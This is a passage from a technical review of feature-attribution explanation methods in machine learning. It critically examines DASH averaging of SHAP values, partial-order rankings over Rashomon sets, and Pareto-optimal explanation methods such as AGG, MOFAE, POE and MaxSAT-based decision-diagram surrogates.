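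The Rashomon property follows from symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method has no built-in preference between them, swapping them in a model gives an equally good model with the opposite ranking. Caraker and colleagues state that any positive correlation is enough, but their proof relies on this symmetry, and some correlated features in the Lending Club data never changed order. They also list zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem, but it can still occur. If the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise and the features are uncorrelated, the coefficients $(1.01, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.01)$ give opposite rankings, yet each raises the mean squared error by only 0.0002. The conflict arises because the features have similar importance, and correlation makes it much more common.

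### How often retraining changes the order

To estimate how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They used XGBoost, a gradient boosting program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. A minority of 10% corresponds to a swap rate of 18% between two randomly chosen models.

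By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was higher among datasets with at least 20 features (93%) than among those with fewer (35%), partly because a single unstable pair makes a dataset count as unstable, and datasets with more features have many more pairs. The 68% therefore gives little information about how many pairs are unstable or how often the most important feature changes.

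Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound. If exactly 10% of all possible models disagree about a pair, a sample of 20 models exceeds the threshold only 32% of the time, so the survey misses many borderline cases. But it can also overcount. If only 5% disagree, a sample still exceeds the threshold 7.5% of the time. A dataset with ten such pairs, if they were independent, would have a 54% chance of counting as unstable even though no pair is truly above the threshold. The share of unstable datasets also varies with the tree settings, and three different settings gave 50%, 62% and 75% on eight of the datasets.

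The problem is worst in the Breast Cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei for 569 tissue samples. Two measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between retrained XGBoost models. Overall, 37% of the 435 pairs of measurements were unstable. That figure fell to 23% when all the models used the same split of the data into training and test sets, instead of each having its own.

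With neural networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. Sampling noise in SHAP explains little of this, because only 11% of the pairs were unstable across repeated SHAP runs on a single network.

A version of SHAP that accounts for correlation between features does not help if the features have equal effects on the outcome. It is unclear how far apart the effects must be for it to help. One table in the preprint gives a flip rate of 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two coefficients, while another gives 0% for the same values.

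### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages each feature's importance over $M$ models trained with different random seeds:

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \varphi_j(f_i)$$

The extra models only produce the explanation, so the deployed model and its predictions do not change. Laberge and colleagues describe two earlier methods that also average over retrained models, both from 2021. Shaikhina and colleagues averaged the attributions, and Schulz and colleagues averaged the features' ranks. DASH differs from Shaikhina and colleagues' method by averaging absolute values. If a feature has a SHAP value of +1 in one model and −1 in another, the ordinary average is 0, while DASH gives an importance of 1.

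Caraker and colleagues compared DASH with other methods on simulated data with two groups of five collinear features. The table gives the flip rates for pairs within a group.

| Method | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | Pairs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on one model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | All |
| DASH, 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | All |
| Ranking only pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 55% |

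DASH reduces the flip rate by a factor of four to five. The confidence-interval method has an even lower flip rate but leaves almost half the pairs undecided. If the number of decided pairs is also a criterion, neither method dominates the other.

If two features were truly interchangeable, an average over 25 models would be equally likely to favour either one, so two independent averages would disagree half the time, just as two single models would. Flip rates of 3% to 4% therefore mean that the features compared in the simulation were not interchangeable, probably because the models shared a dataset in which chance had given some features a slight advantage. If so, DASH correctly finds the advantage in that dataset, but the other feature might have the advantage in a new sample.

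### How many models an average needs

The number of models needed depends on how large the difference between two features is relative to the variation between models. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their mean importances over all retrained models, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the difference from one model to the next. If the average is approximately Gaussian, it has the wrong order with probability

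$$\Phi\left( -\frac{\Delta \sqrt{M}}{\sigma} \right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To keep this probability at or below 5%, one needs

$$M \ge 2.71 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, three models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so it takes about 120 models. The table compares the flip rates that Caraker and colleagues observed for this pair with two predictions from the formula: how often an average ranks the pair in the wrong order, and how often two independent averages disagree.

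| Models averaged | Observed flip rate | Predicted wrong order | Predicted disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 44% | 49% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 32% | 43% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 23% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 14% | 25% |
| 120 | – | 5% | 10% |

Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same models and gave the same result. The zero for 50 models therefore does not show that the ranking has settled. They still conclude that DASH has found the true order, with worst perimeter slightly ahead, but their own significance test does not support this. Under that test, a pair is undecided if the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors, and here the difference is about $0.15 \times \sqrt{50}$, or 1.06, standard errors.

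According to their summary, 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%. This may hold for pairs with a clear difference, but on Breast Cancer the highest flip rate for a pair was still 48% with 25 models.

Training 25 models for every explanation can also take a lot of compute. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only for pairs of features whose order remains in doubt, which they estimate would take about 12 models on average.

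### Are there only two families of methods?

Caraker and colleagues claim that every method that produces a definite ranking belongs to one of two families. They describe a method by its stability $S$, its unfaithfulness $U$ and whether its ranking is total. $S$ is the expected rank correlation between two runs of the method. $U$ is the probability that the ranking of two interchangeable features contradicts a randomly chosen retrained model.

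| Family | Stability $S$ | Unfaithfulness $U$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of a single model | Below 1 | ½ | Total |
| Averages such as DASH | Approaches 1 as $M$ grows | 0 | Has ties |

This "design-space theorem" excludes methods that report probabilities, confidence intervals or sets of rankings. Even with that restriction, its two families don't include every total ranking. Listing the features alphabetically gives $S = 1$, because the list never changes, and $U = ½$ for interchangeable features, because the list disagrees with half the models about their order. This makes it too stable for the single-model family and too unfaithful for the other.

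By these three scores, the alphabetical list dominates every explanation in the single-model family, since it is equally unfaithful and total but more stable. Almost nobody would prefer it, so the scores must leave out something important. A single-model explanation is accurate about the model it came from, but $U$ compares it with a model drawn at random. $U$ also excludes pairs of features from different groups, where an alphabetical order can be badly wrong.

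The proof has a gap here. It shows that a method must have $U$ above 0 if it averages several models and gives a total ranking, but it does not show that such a method belongs to the single-model family. Caraker and colleagues also assign the method based on confidence intervals to that family, but it does not fit, since its rankings are not total.

### Is DASH Pareto-optimal?

Caraker and colleagues argue that, among methods that report ties for interchangeable features, no unbiased method orders the other pairs more reliably than DASH with the same number of models. A method is unbiased if its score for each feature averages out, over many repetitions, to $\mu_j$, the feature's mean importance over all retrained models. To establish this optimality claim, they have to show that no unbiased method has a lower variance than DASH, that a lower variance means a more reliable order, and that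 DASH reports ties for interchangeable features.

For the variance, they use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu_j) \ge \frac{1}{M \, I}$$

$I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one model's score gives about $\mu_j$. Caraker and colleagues set $I = 1/\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the score between models. The bound is then $\sigma_j^2/M$, which is the variance of an average of $M$ scores. But this value of $I$ is correct for Gaussian scores and can be too low for others. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the bound is $\sigma_j^2/(2M)$. The median comes close to this bound when $M$ is large, so it needs only about half as many models as the mean for the same variance. Caraker and colleagues recommend the median for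 heavy-tailed scores, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that DASH is optimal.

The Gaussian assumption looks reasonable for some models. A normality test on the Breast Cancer results found no clear departure from it for 412 of the 435 pairs. The assumption fails for Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a collinear group and give the others a coefficient of zero. A feature's score then jumps between zero and a positive value across retrainings.

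Restricting the comparison can also repair this step. If a method must be a weighted average with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, its variance is $\sigma_j^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, which is lowest when all the weights are equal. The mean also has the lowest variance among methods that are unbiased for every distribution with finite variance, not just the actual one. Inferring a more reliable order from a lower variance still requires the averages to be roughly Gaussian, which is usually a mild assumption for 25 or more models.

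The result depends heavily on the condition that methods be unbiased. Suppose $\mu_j$ is slightly higher than $\mu_k$, and DASH finds the right order 95% of the time. A method that always puts $j$ above $k$, regardless of the models, is always right. If it treats all other pairs as DASH does, it dominates DASH on the theorem's stability measure. It is reasonable to exclude this method, because nobody knows in advance which order is right. But the condition also excludes sensible methods that combine the models' scores with outside information, such as results from similar datasets. Caraker and colleagues reply that a large enough bias would reverse the true order. That is true only of a bias towards the less important feature, since a bias towards the more important one makes the right order more likely.

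Exact ties are the weakest part of the argument. The proof requires a balanced ensemble, in which each feature of a collinear group is chosen first in the same number of models. With two features and 25 models this is impossible because 25 is odd. With five interchangeable features, the chance that each comes first in exactly five of 25 models is about 0.2%. The proof also requires each feature's importance to be proportional to how often the trees use it, with the same constant in every model. On the Breast Cancer dataset, the ratio of importance to use typically varied by 35% for trees with a single split and by 66% for trees of depth 6.

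In practice, DASH almost always gives interchangeable features slightly different scores and so ranks one above the other. This agrees with the simulation, where it ranked every pair. Ranking interchangeable features contradicts half the models, so $U$ is ½ instead of 0.

Caraker and colleagues' recommended workflow produces ties by applying the significance test to the averages, but the optimality theorem covers only the averages. With the test, DASH occasionally separates interchangeable features and leaves some different ones tied. The ties may also fail to form a consistent ranking. If differences below 0.15 count as ties, a feature scoring 1.0 ties with one scoring 0.9, which ties with one scoring 0.8, yet the first ranks above the third.

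If the scores are close to Gaussian and no outside information is available, a plain average is still the most reliable way to estimate the features' mean importance from a given number of retrained models.

### What the machine-checked proofs establish

Caraker and colleagues present their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They report 305 checked theorems and lemmas based on 16 axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. AI agents wrote most of the Lean code in a single session, but this matters little for correctness, since the checker accepts only valid steps. Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms.

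The checker does not test whether the axioms describe real models. One of them concerns how gradient boosting divides credit between collinear features. The feature chosen first takes the signal that the two share and leaves only the remainder for the other. The axiom implies that trees use the first feature $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times as often as the other. At a correlation of 0.9 this ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratios were much lower:

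| Depth of the trees | Measured ratio at $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.49 |

A corrected formula, $1/(1 - \alpha\rho^2)$ with $\alpha$ of about 0.6, fits trees of depth 1 well. Caraker and colleagues accept that their quantitative formulas give only orders of magnitude.

A proof checked in Lean also establishes only the formal statement, which may be narrower than its English description. Lean can confirm that equal-weight averaging has a certain variance under stated assumptions, but not that "no third option exists", because that depends on which methods the definitions allow.

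### Reporting only what all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues take a more cautious approach than averaging. They rank feature $i$ above feature $j$ only if every model in the Rashomon set does. All other pairs are incomparable, so the result is a partial order instead of a total ranking.

They illustrate the approach with a function of four features in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play exactly the same role, $x_3$ has a smaller effect and $x_4$ has none. Five neural networks learned the function about equally well. The table shows the SHAP values of the averaged model at an input where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal.

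| Feature | SHAP value of the averaged model |
|---|---|
| $x_2$ | 4.65 |
| $x_1$ | 3.90 |
| $x_3$ | 2.23 |
| $x_4$ | −0.15 |

The average puts $x_2$ above $x_1$, although the function treats them alike. Four of the five networks also gave this order. The one that did not had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to ignore it. The partial order puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above $x_4$, but leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ incomparable.

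Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in their partial order also holds in the rankings that Shaikhina and colleagues and Schulz and colleagues obtain by averaging. The same is true of DASH if it averages models from the same Rashomon set, because a feature that is more important in every model also has a higher average importance. The partial order therefore never contradicts DASH. DASH ranks more pairs of features but often contradicts at least one of the good models, which the partial order never does, so neither approach dominates the other on these two criteria.

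Requiring unanimity has drawbacks. If 24 of 25 models rank a pair of features the same way, the partial order leaves the pair undecided and does not show how many models agreed. The result also depends on $\epsilon$, since accepting slightly worse models can only remove relations. Finding every good model is usually impractical. Laberge and colleagues have methods for linear and additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks in general. A developer who trains 25 models instead may miss disagreements. If 5% of good models rank a pair in the opposite order, there is a 28% chance that none of the 25 does.

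"Incomparable" also means something different from "tied". Suppose half of all retrained Lasso models use only salary and the other half use only bonus. DASH gives the two features about the same moderate importance, which suggests that models typically rely on both, although none does. In the partial order, the two features are incomparable, which means only that good models rank them differently.

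### Explaining one model or a class of models

The Lasso example matters to applicants who are refused a loan. When income and debt-to-income ratio are collinear, Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender's notice call them "jointly the primary risk factors", wording they describe as stable, honest and compliant. But if the deployed model uses only income, the statement is false for that model, and an applicant who improves only their debt-to-income ratio gains nothing. The American rules that Shanklin and colleagues examined require reasons that accurately describe the factors actually considered, which suggests that the notice should describe the deployed model.

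In Caraker and colleagues' simulation of loan applications, DASH gave every refused applicant a stable main reason, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases. This does not show that the reason was right for the model that made the decision. When the main reason differs between models, any single reason is wrong for at least one of them.

Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining one model, which they associate with faithfulness, and explaining a class of models, which they associate with stability. The theorem shows that one ranking cannot serve both goals when good models disagree, but it does not rule out achieving either goal alone. An explanation of a fixed model does not have to match another model's. Even retraining need not change the ranking. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling, all 50 seeds gave the same ranking.

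This distinction also limits their warning about discrimination audits. They prove that if a proxy for a protected characteristic and an ordinary feature are collinear and similarly important, audits of two separately trained models reach opposite conclusions half the time. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same method should get the same scores, apart from sampling noise. The theorem does matter if the auditor trains a replica, or if the lender retrains the model and relies on the old audit.

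For other purposes, an explanation should describe the class of models. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict cancer has no special interest in the model that one random seed produced. On the Breast Cancer dataset, the order of mean radius and mean perimeter flipped in 28% of comparisons, and the order of mean concavity and mean concave points flipped in 42%. Caraker and colleagues report that published studies present such orders as stable. A tie or a partial order would be more accurate. But even a ranking on which all XGBoost models agree might not hold for other kinds of model, let alone describe the causes of the disease.

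Someone who needs both kinds of information can ask for both. Caraker and colleagues advise engineers debugging a deployed model to report that model's SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the DASH ranking. Similarly, a lender could state that income was the main reason for a refusal and record internally that it was also the main reason in 14 of 25 retrained models. This does not contradict the theorem, because the stated reason applies only to the deployed model, while the count describes the whole class of models.

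## Methods that search for the best trade-offs

DASH averages explanations of many retrained models. Other methods keep the model fixed and search for an explanation that scores well on chosen criteria. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) sets out three criteria that later methods adopted: high faithfulness, low sensitivity to small input changes and low complexity. It also develops a way to learn combinations of existing explanations. One of Bhatt and colleagues' schemes combines an input's Shapley values with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data (described in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024). They improved one criterion at a time and left finding good combinations of criteria to future work.

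### Mixing existing explanations

AGG, the method of Decker and colleagues, starts from the scores that $k$ explanation methods give for the same prediction. It looks for the best weighted average of them:

$$\phi^\omega = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \phi^i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i = 1$$

To find the weights, AGG runs all $k$ methods on the input, samples random perturbations and minimises a loss over that sample. If the loss is infidelity, the combined explanation's error under each perturbation is the weighted average of the individual explanations' errors. The mean squared error is then a convex quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver finds the global minimum. The same is true of average sensitivity with squared distances, because the change in the combined explanation is the weighted average of the changes in the individual explanations. The sum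 of the two losses is also quadratic, so AGG can optimise both together.

Mixing helps when the ingredients make different errors. If $e_i$ is the error of ingredient $i$ and $\bar e$ the error of the mix, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar e^2] = \sum_i \omega_i \, \mathbb{E}[e_i^2] - \sum_i \omega_i \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(e_i - \bar e)^2\bigr]$$

The last term is never negative, so the mix's loss is at most the weighted average of its ingredients' losses. AGG can also put all the weight on one ingredient, so its best mix is at least as good as the best ingredient on the sampled perturbations. Decker and colleagues write the last term using differences between the ingredients' scores, which is correct for infidelity but not for average sensitivity. The constant explanations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a sensitivity of 0, yet their formula would give an equal mix of them a loss of −½. For sensitivity,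 the term has to compare how the ingredients' scores change when the input is perturbed.

The earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ shows what mixing can achieve. Suppose a perturbation removes $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, with equal probability. The output falls by 1 in every case.

| Explanation | Contributions | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 1/3 |
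| Shapley value | ½, ½ | 1/6 |
| Best mix of gradient and occlusion | 1, ½ | 1/6 |
| Best mix of all three | ⅔, ⅔ | 1/9 |

Mixing the gradient and occlusion halves their infidelity. The pair of scores $(⅔, ⅔)$ has the lowest possible infidelity, but AGG can reach it only if the Shapley value is one of the methods it combines. The gradient and occlusion both give $x_1$ a contribution of 1, so every average of them does too.

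Weights that suit the sampled perturbations may do less well on new ones. Decker and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortfall from the best possible mix is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of sampled perturbations, so quadrupling $m$ halves the bound.

They fitted the weights on 50 perturbations per image and tested them on 200 new ones, using 500 ImageNet images. For robustness, they mixed seven gradient-based methods on five networks. The table gives some of the results for one network, ResNet18. VarGrad scores features by the variance of the gradient around the input. For the infidelity and correlation columns, they replaced removed pixels with zeros.

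| Explanation | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Relative input stability (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.483 | 3.61 | 3.21 | 0.44 |
| VarGrad | 0.553 | 7.22 | 3.18 | 0.42 |
| Equal mix of all seven | 0.529 | 5.33 | 3.16 | 0.43 |
| AGG for robustness | 0.410 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 0.46 |
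| AGG for faithfulness | 0.471 | 5.73 | 2.82 | 0.47 |
| AGG for both | 0.427 | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.49 |

On this network, AGG for robustness dominated all seven ingredients, with better averages than each of them on all twelve measures that Decker and colleagues reported for this set, although it had optimised only one. This is good evidence that a single method can beat several established ones on faithfulness and robustness at once. It is not best at everything, however, because the other two versions of AGG had lower infidelity.

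The result also depended on which methods were combined. In a second experiment, Decker and colleagues used a set that included Grad-CAM, a variant of the CAM heatmap method. On ResNet18, AGG for robustness had an infidelity of 2.956, slightly worse than Grad-CAM (2.922) and SmoothGrad (2.916). On all five networks, AGG for both criteria had lower infidelity than every method it combined, but Grad-CAM had a higher faithfulness correlation on three of the networks.

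The best weights varied between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and the methods given the most weight differed between networks. This supports choosing the weights separately for each prediction, but doing so may make the explanations less robust than the minimised loss suggests. The optimisation keeps the weights fixed while the input changes slightly, whereas a user who runs AGG again on the changed input gets new weights.

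AGG can also choose a method's settings. Decker and colleagues mixed six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and how many patches they allowed to have non-zero scores. AGG gave more weight to the versions with few non-zero scores when the object filled less than 20% of the image than when it filled more than 60%. However, AGG has to run every method it combines for each prediction, and it cannot correct a weakness they all share.

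### Evolving a population of explanations

In *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity as separate objectives. Their method, MOFAE, uses a multi-objective genetic algorithm. Such algorithms start with a population of candidates, score them on every objective, favour those that no other candidate dominates, and create new candidates by combining and randomly altering the survivors. After many rounds, the population should lie close to the Pareto front. The user gets a collection of explanations with different trade-offs and doesn't have to weight the objectives in advance.

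Wang and colleagues compared MOFAE with six other feature attribution methods on eight datasets. They report that it can provide explanations with higher faithfulness, lower sensitivity and lower complexity than the other methods, and a more diverse range of trade-offs. This claim needs care because MOFAE offers a collection of explanations, and the most faithful one may not be the simplest. The collection can therefore beat the other methods on each criterion without containing any single explanation that beats them on all three. MOFAE also optimises the same three properties that the comparison measures.

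Evolutionary search can also tune an existing method. *EVO-LRP* (2025) applies it to layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through a network layer by layer. The search optimises one or two measures at a time, chosen from faithfulness correlation, average sensitivity and sparseness. It does not need their gradients, so it also works for measures that are hard to optimise in other ways.

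### Calculating the best explanation directly

POE (property optimized explanations), the method of Tadesse and colleagues, needs neither ingredients nor random search. It treats the scores themselves as the unknowns. If the user knows in advance which $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ need explaining, POE can choose their explanations $w_1, \dots, w_N$ by minimising

$$\sum_{n} \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{n < m} S_{nm} \lVert w_n - w_m \rVert^2$$

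The first sum is gradient matching and the second is pairwise difference, where $S_{nm}$ measures how similar two inputs are. The user can add terms for smoothness or complexity, or replace gradient matching with function matching. With the two terms above, the problem is a quadratic programme with an exact solution. Other choices give programmes that standard solvers can also handle, including one where robustness depends on the largest difference between explanations.

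In their main comparison, Tadesse and colleagues set every $S_{nm}$ to 1. The solution then has a very simple form, which one can find by setting the derivative to zero:

$$w_n = \bar g + \frac{\nabla f(x_n) - \bar g}{1 + \lambda N}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient over all $N$ inputs. POE moves every gradient the same fraction of the way towards this average. For $x^2$ at the inputs 0 and 2, with $\lambda = ½$, the fraction is one half, which gives the explanation $(1, 3)$ from earlier.

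Setting every similarity to 1 treats inputs at opposite ends of the range as neighbours, so the loss measures how much explanations vary over the whole range. Input robustness, however, usually concerns only small changes to the input.

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME, AGG and MOFAE on eight simple functions of three features, such as sums of cubes, sines and exponentials, with each feature between −5 and 5. On most of the functions, only POE covered the whole front. We can calculate how far SmoothGrad falls from the front in the one-feature versions. The values in the table are for a noise width of 1 and unlimited samples. The faithfulness loss is averaged over inputs, and variation is the variance of the scores across the range, which is proportional to the robustness loss.

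| Model | SmoothGrad's faithfulness loss | SmoothGrad's variation | POE's variation at the same faithfulness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | 9 | 500 | 375 |
| $e^x$ | 463 | 2,395 | 66 |
| $\sin x$ | 0.073 | 0.160 | 0.152 |

SmoothGrad is almost on the Pareto front for the sine function and very far from it for the exponential. In the experiments, changing LIME's sampling width did not reliably improve one criterion at the expense of the other. For the exponential and one of the sine-based functions, it could make LIME's explanations worse on both.

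AGG did badly when the explanations it combined did badly. Tadesse and colleagues gave it three SmoothGrad and three LIME explanations, and for the cubic function none of its mixes reached the Pareto front. One reason is that SmoothGrad adds a constant to the gradient of $x^3$ at every noise width, so no mix of the SmoothGrad explanations varies less than the gradient does. AGG could have reached every point on POE's front by combining just the gradient and the constant explanation $\bar g$, because POE's solution is itself a mix of these two. The comparison may also understate what AGG can do because it used one set of weights for all inputs, whereas Decker and colleagues choose new weights for each prediction.

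On the cubic and exponential functions, MOFAE missed the explanations with low robustness loss, and on a cubic function with interactions between features, it returned some explanations not on the front. Adding complexity as a third criterion made its coverage worse. For one function, it covered the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness well but missed many explanations with low complexity. A genetic algorithm also gives the user little control over where on the front its explanations fall, whereas with POE the user can adjust the weights and calculate a new explanation.

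### How much POE's win proves

POE's advantage in this comparison follows largely from its definition, because it minimises a weighted sum of the same losses used to score the methods. With positive weights, no explanation can dominate an exact minimum of that sum, so it was predictable that no other method would beat POE. The informative results are how far the other methods fall short and on which functions.

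A different measure can reverse the result. POE's explanation $(1, 3)$ for $x^2$ is Pareto-optimal under gradient matching, but under function matching the constant explanation $(2, 2)$ dominates both it and the gradient. POE can optimise function matching instead, but the user has to know which measure fits the question. The tests of AGG on measures it had not optimised are stronger evidence in this respect.

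The evidence on large models is also limited. Tadesse and colleagues compared the methods on a pretrained ResNet using ten images. In that test, POE's explanations were Pareto-optimal, while those of the other methods either clustered in one corner of the Pareto front or were not on it. On low-dimensional inputs, POE took less than 0.01 seconds for each choice of weights, compared with 0.13 for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. However, POE becomes slower when it must solve a large quadratic programme, and Tadesse and colleagues name scalability as a limitation.

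If the inputs are not known in advance, POE uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements. It treats the gradients at a set of sample inputs as measurements of an ideal explanation function. A formula called a kernel sets how closely the explanations of two inputs should be related. Tadesse and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the most probable function approaches the one that minimises the weighted losses. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet images and up to 1,000 samples, the total loss quickly approached that of the exact calculation. The test confirms that the approximation works for the chosen losses, but it does not compare the explanations with those from other methods.

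The link to Gaussian processes also changes what robustness means. The similarity of two inputs becomes minus their entry in the inverse kernel matrix, which can be negative. For three inputs spaced one kernel width apart, a Gaussian kernel gives neighbours a similarity of about 1.5 and the outer two about −0.7. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 then have a robustness loss of 0.34, while scores of 0, 1 and 0 have a loss of 3.04. If all similarities were 1, the losses would be 6 and 2. The Gaussian process measure therefore gives a low loss to steady trends that the simpler measure penalises.

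### Small surrogate models with a proof

Some methods can prove that nothing in a stated class dominates their explanations, but for a different pair of criteria than faithfulness and stability. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explains a whole model with a small decision diagram, a flow chart of questions that ends in a predicted output. Its two criteria are accuracy and explainability. Accuracy measures faithfulness as the share of sampled inputs on which the diagram agrees with the model. Explainability is higher for diagrams with fewer questions and for questions that the user prefers.

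One of their examples is a monitor that decides whether an aircraft taxiing on a runway can trust its camera system. Three of the Pareto-optimal diagrams were:

| Diagram | Accuracy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| One question, about the time of day | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Two questions, about starting position and time | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Five questions, including cloud type | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Reducing the diagram from five questions to two lowers accuracy by only 0.04. In the two-question diagram, the monitor treats the camera as reliable if the aircraft starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, or within 2.5 metres in the morning. A method that returned only the most accurate diagram would not have included this simpler one.

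Torfah and colleagues find such diagrams with a MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the best way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Some conditions are compulsory and ensure that the diagram is valid. Others are optional and add to a total when they are met, for example when the diagram classifies a sample as the model does or leaves out a question. The solution with the highest total is Pareto-optimal. The algorithm then searches separately for more explainable diagrams and for more accurate ones, and keeps dividing the remaining space until it has found every Pareto-optimal pair of explainability and accuracy scores. Unlike a search that only varies the weights, it doesn't miss unsupported points.

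The proof applies to the chosen class of diagrams and the sampled inputs. To extend it to the whole model, Torfah and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory. Suppose the class contains $|\mathcal{E}|$ diagrams. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the most accurate diagram on the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class if the sample size is at least

$$\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{E}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{2 \ln(2|\mathcal{E}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

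The smaller sample size on the left is enough only if some diagram in the class reproduces the model exactly. Torfah and colleagues assume this, and for the aircraft monitor they use 333 samples with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$. Without the assumption, they would need nearly 14,000. The assumption is plausible here because the monitor is itself a decision tree. It is more doubtful for their bank loan model, a neural network with five hidden layers of 200 units each.

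Adding samples enlarges the logical formula and slows the search. Most searches for a single diagram took less than 20 seconds, but with 608 samples from the loan model, the slowest took almost 22 minutes. Adding features also greatly increases the number of possible diagrams.

Joshi and colleagues deal with this problem by replacing the global guarantee with a local one. Their tool, ALPO, first uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds many decision trees step by step and concentrates on promising ones. A logical solver then checks whether any tree dominates a candidate by a small margin. If one does, it replaces the candidate, and the check repeats until the solver proves that no such tree exists, which makes the candidate locally Pareto-optimal. The user can stop the search at any time and keep the trees found so far.

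With a 20-minute limit, the tool of Torfah and colleagues found the complete front for two of the four main test problems, those with three and four features. The first phase of ALPO found eight of the twelve Pareto-optimal points on these two problems. On the other two, with six and eight features, the older tool found no points. ALPO produced at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally Pareto-optimal.

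In three of the four problems, the local guarantee is stronger than it sounds because it is local only in accuracy, where the margin is about 0.02. All questions in these problems are equally desirable, and the explainability scores of the allowed trees range only from 15 to 19, so the margin of 5 covers the entire range.

The guarantee of optimality is weaker for the model than for the sample, because Joshi and colleagues use samples that estimate a tree's accuracy only to within 0.25, with 90% confidence. In the aircraft problem, the second phase replaced a tree with an accuracy of 0.916 with an equally explainable one with an accuracy of 0.918, a difference of about one sampled case. The second tree is provably better on the sample, but the first could easily be more accurate on the model as a whole.

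### Choosing a trade-off for a task

All these methods leave the user to choose among Pareto-optimal explanations. To guide this choice, Tadesse and colleagues draw on two sets of user studies. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that faithfulness mattered more than low complexity when people audited a model, and that robustness mattered more than faithfulness when they reasoned about "what if" questions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) found that smoothness mattered more than faithfulness when people tried to detect a model's biases.

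Tadesse and colleagues suggest reasons for the first two results. Auditors need every detail because a small one may reveal a breach of the rules. People who ask what would happen in a new case have to extrapolate, so a general trend may help them more than local detail.

The example of $x^2$ illustrates the second point. Suppose someone wants to know how the output changes if $x$ rises from 0 to 2. The output rises by 4. The gradient at 0 predicts no change, the score of 1 from the explanation $(1, 3)$ predicts a rise of 2, and the score of 2 from $(2, 2)$ predicts the correct rise of 4. The explanation that matches the gradients less closely is therefore more faithful for this larger change. But an auditor who asks whether a tiny change at input 0 affects the output needs the gradient's score of 0. Some of the apparent preference for robustness may therefore be a preference for a measure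 of faithfulness that suits the task.

A smooth heatmap gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, which helps with bias detection by making it easier to see that a network relies on the background or on a caption. Too much smoothing, however, would blur a cue that occupies only a few pixels. SmoothGrad does not aim to give neighbouring pixels similar scores. In two image examples, Tadesse and colleagues show that POE can adjust smoothness and robustness separately.

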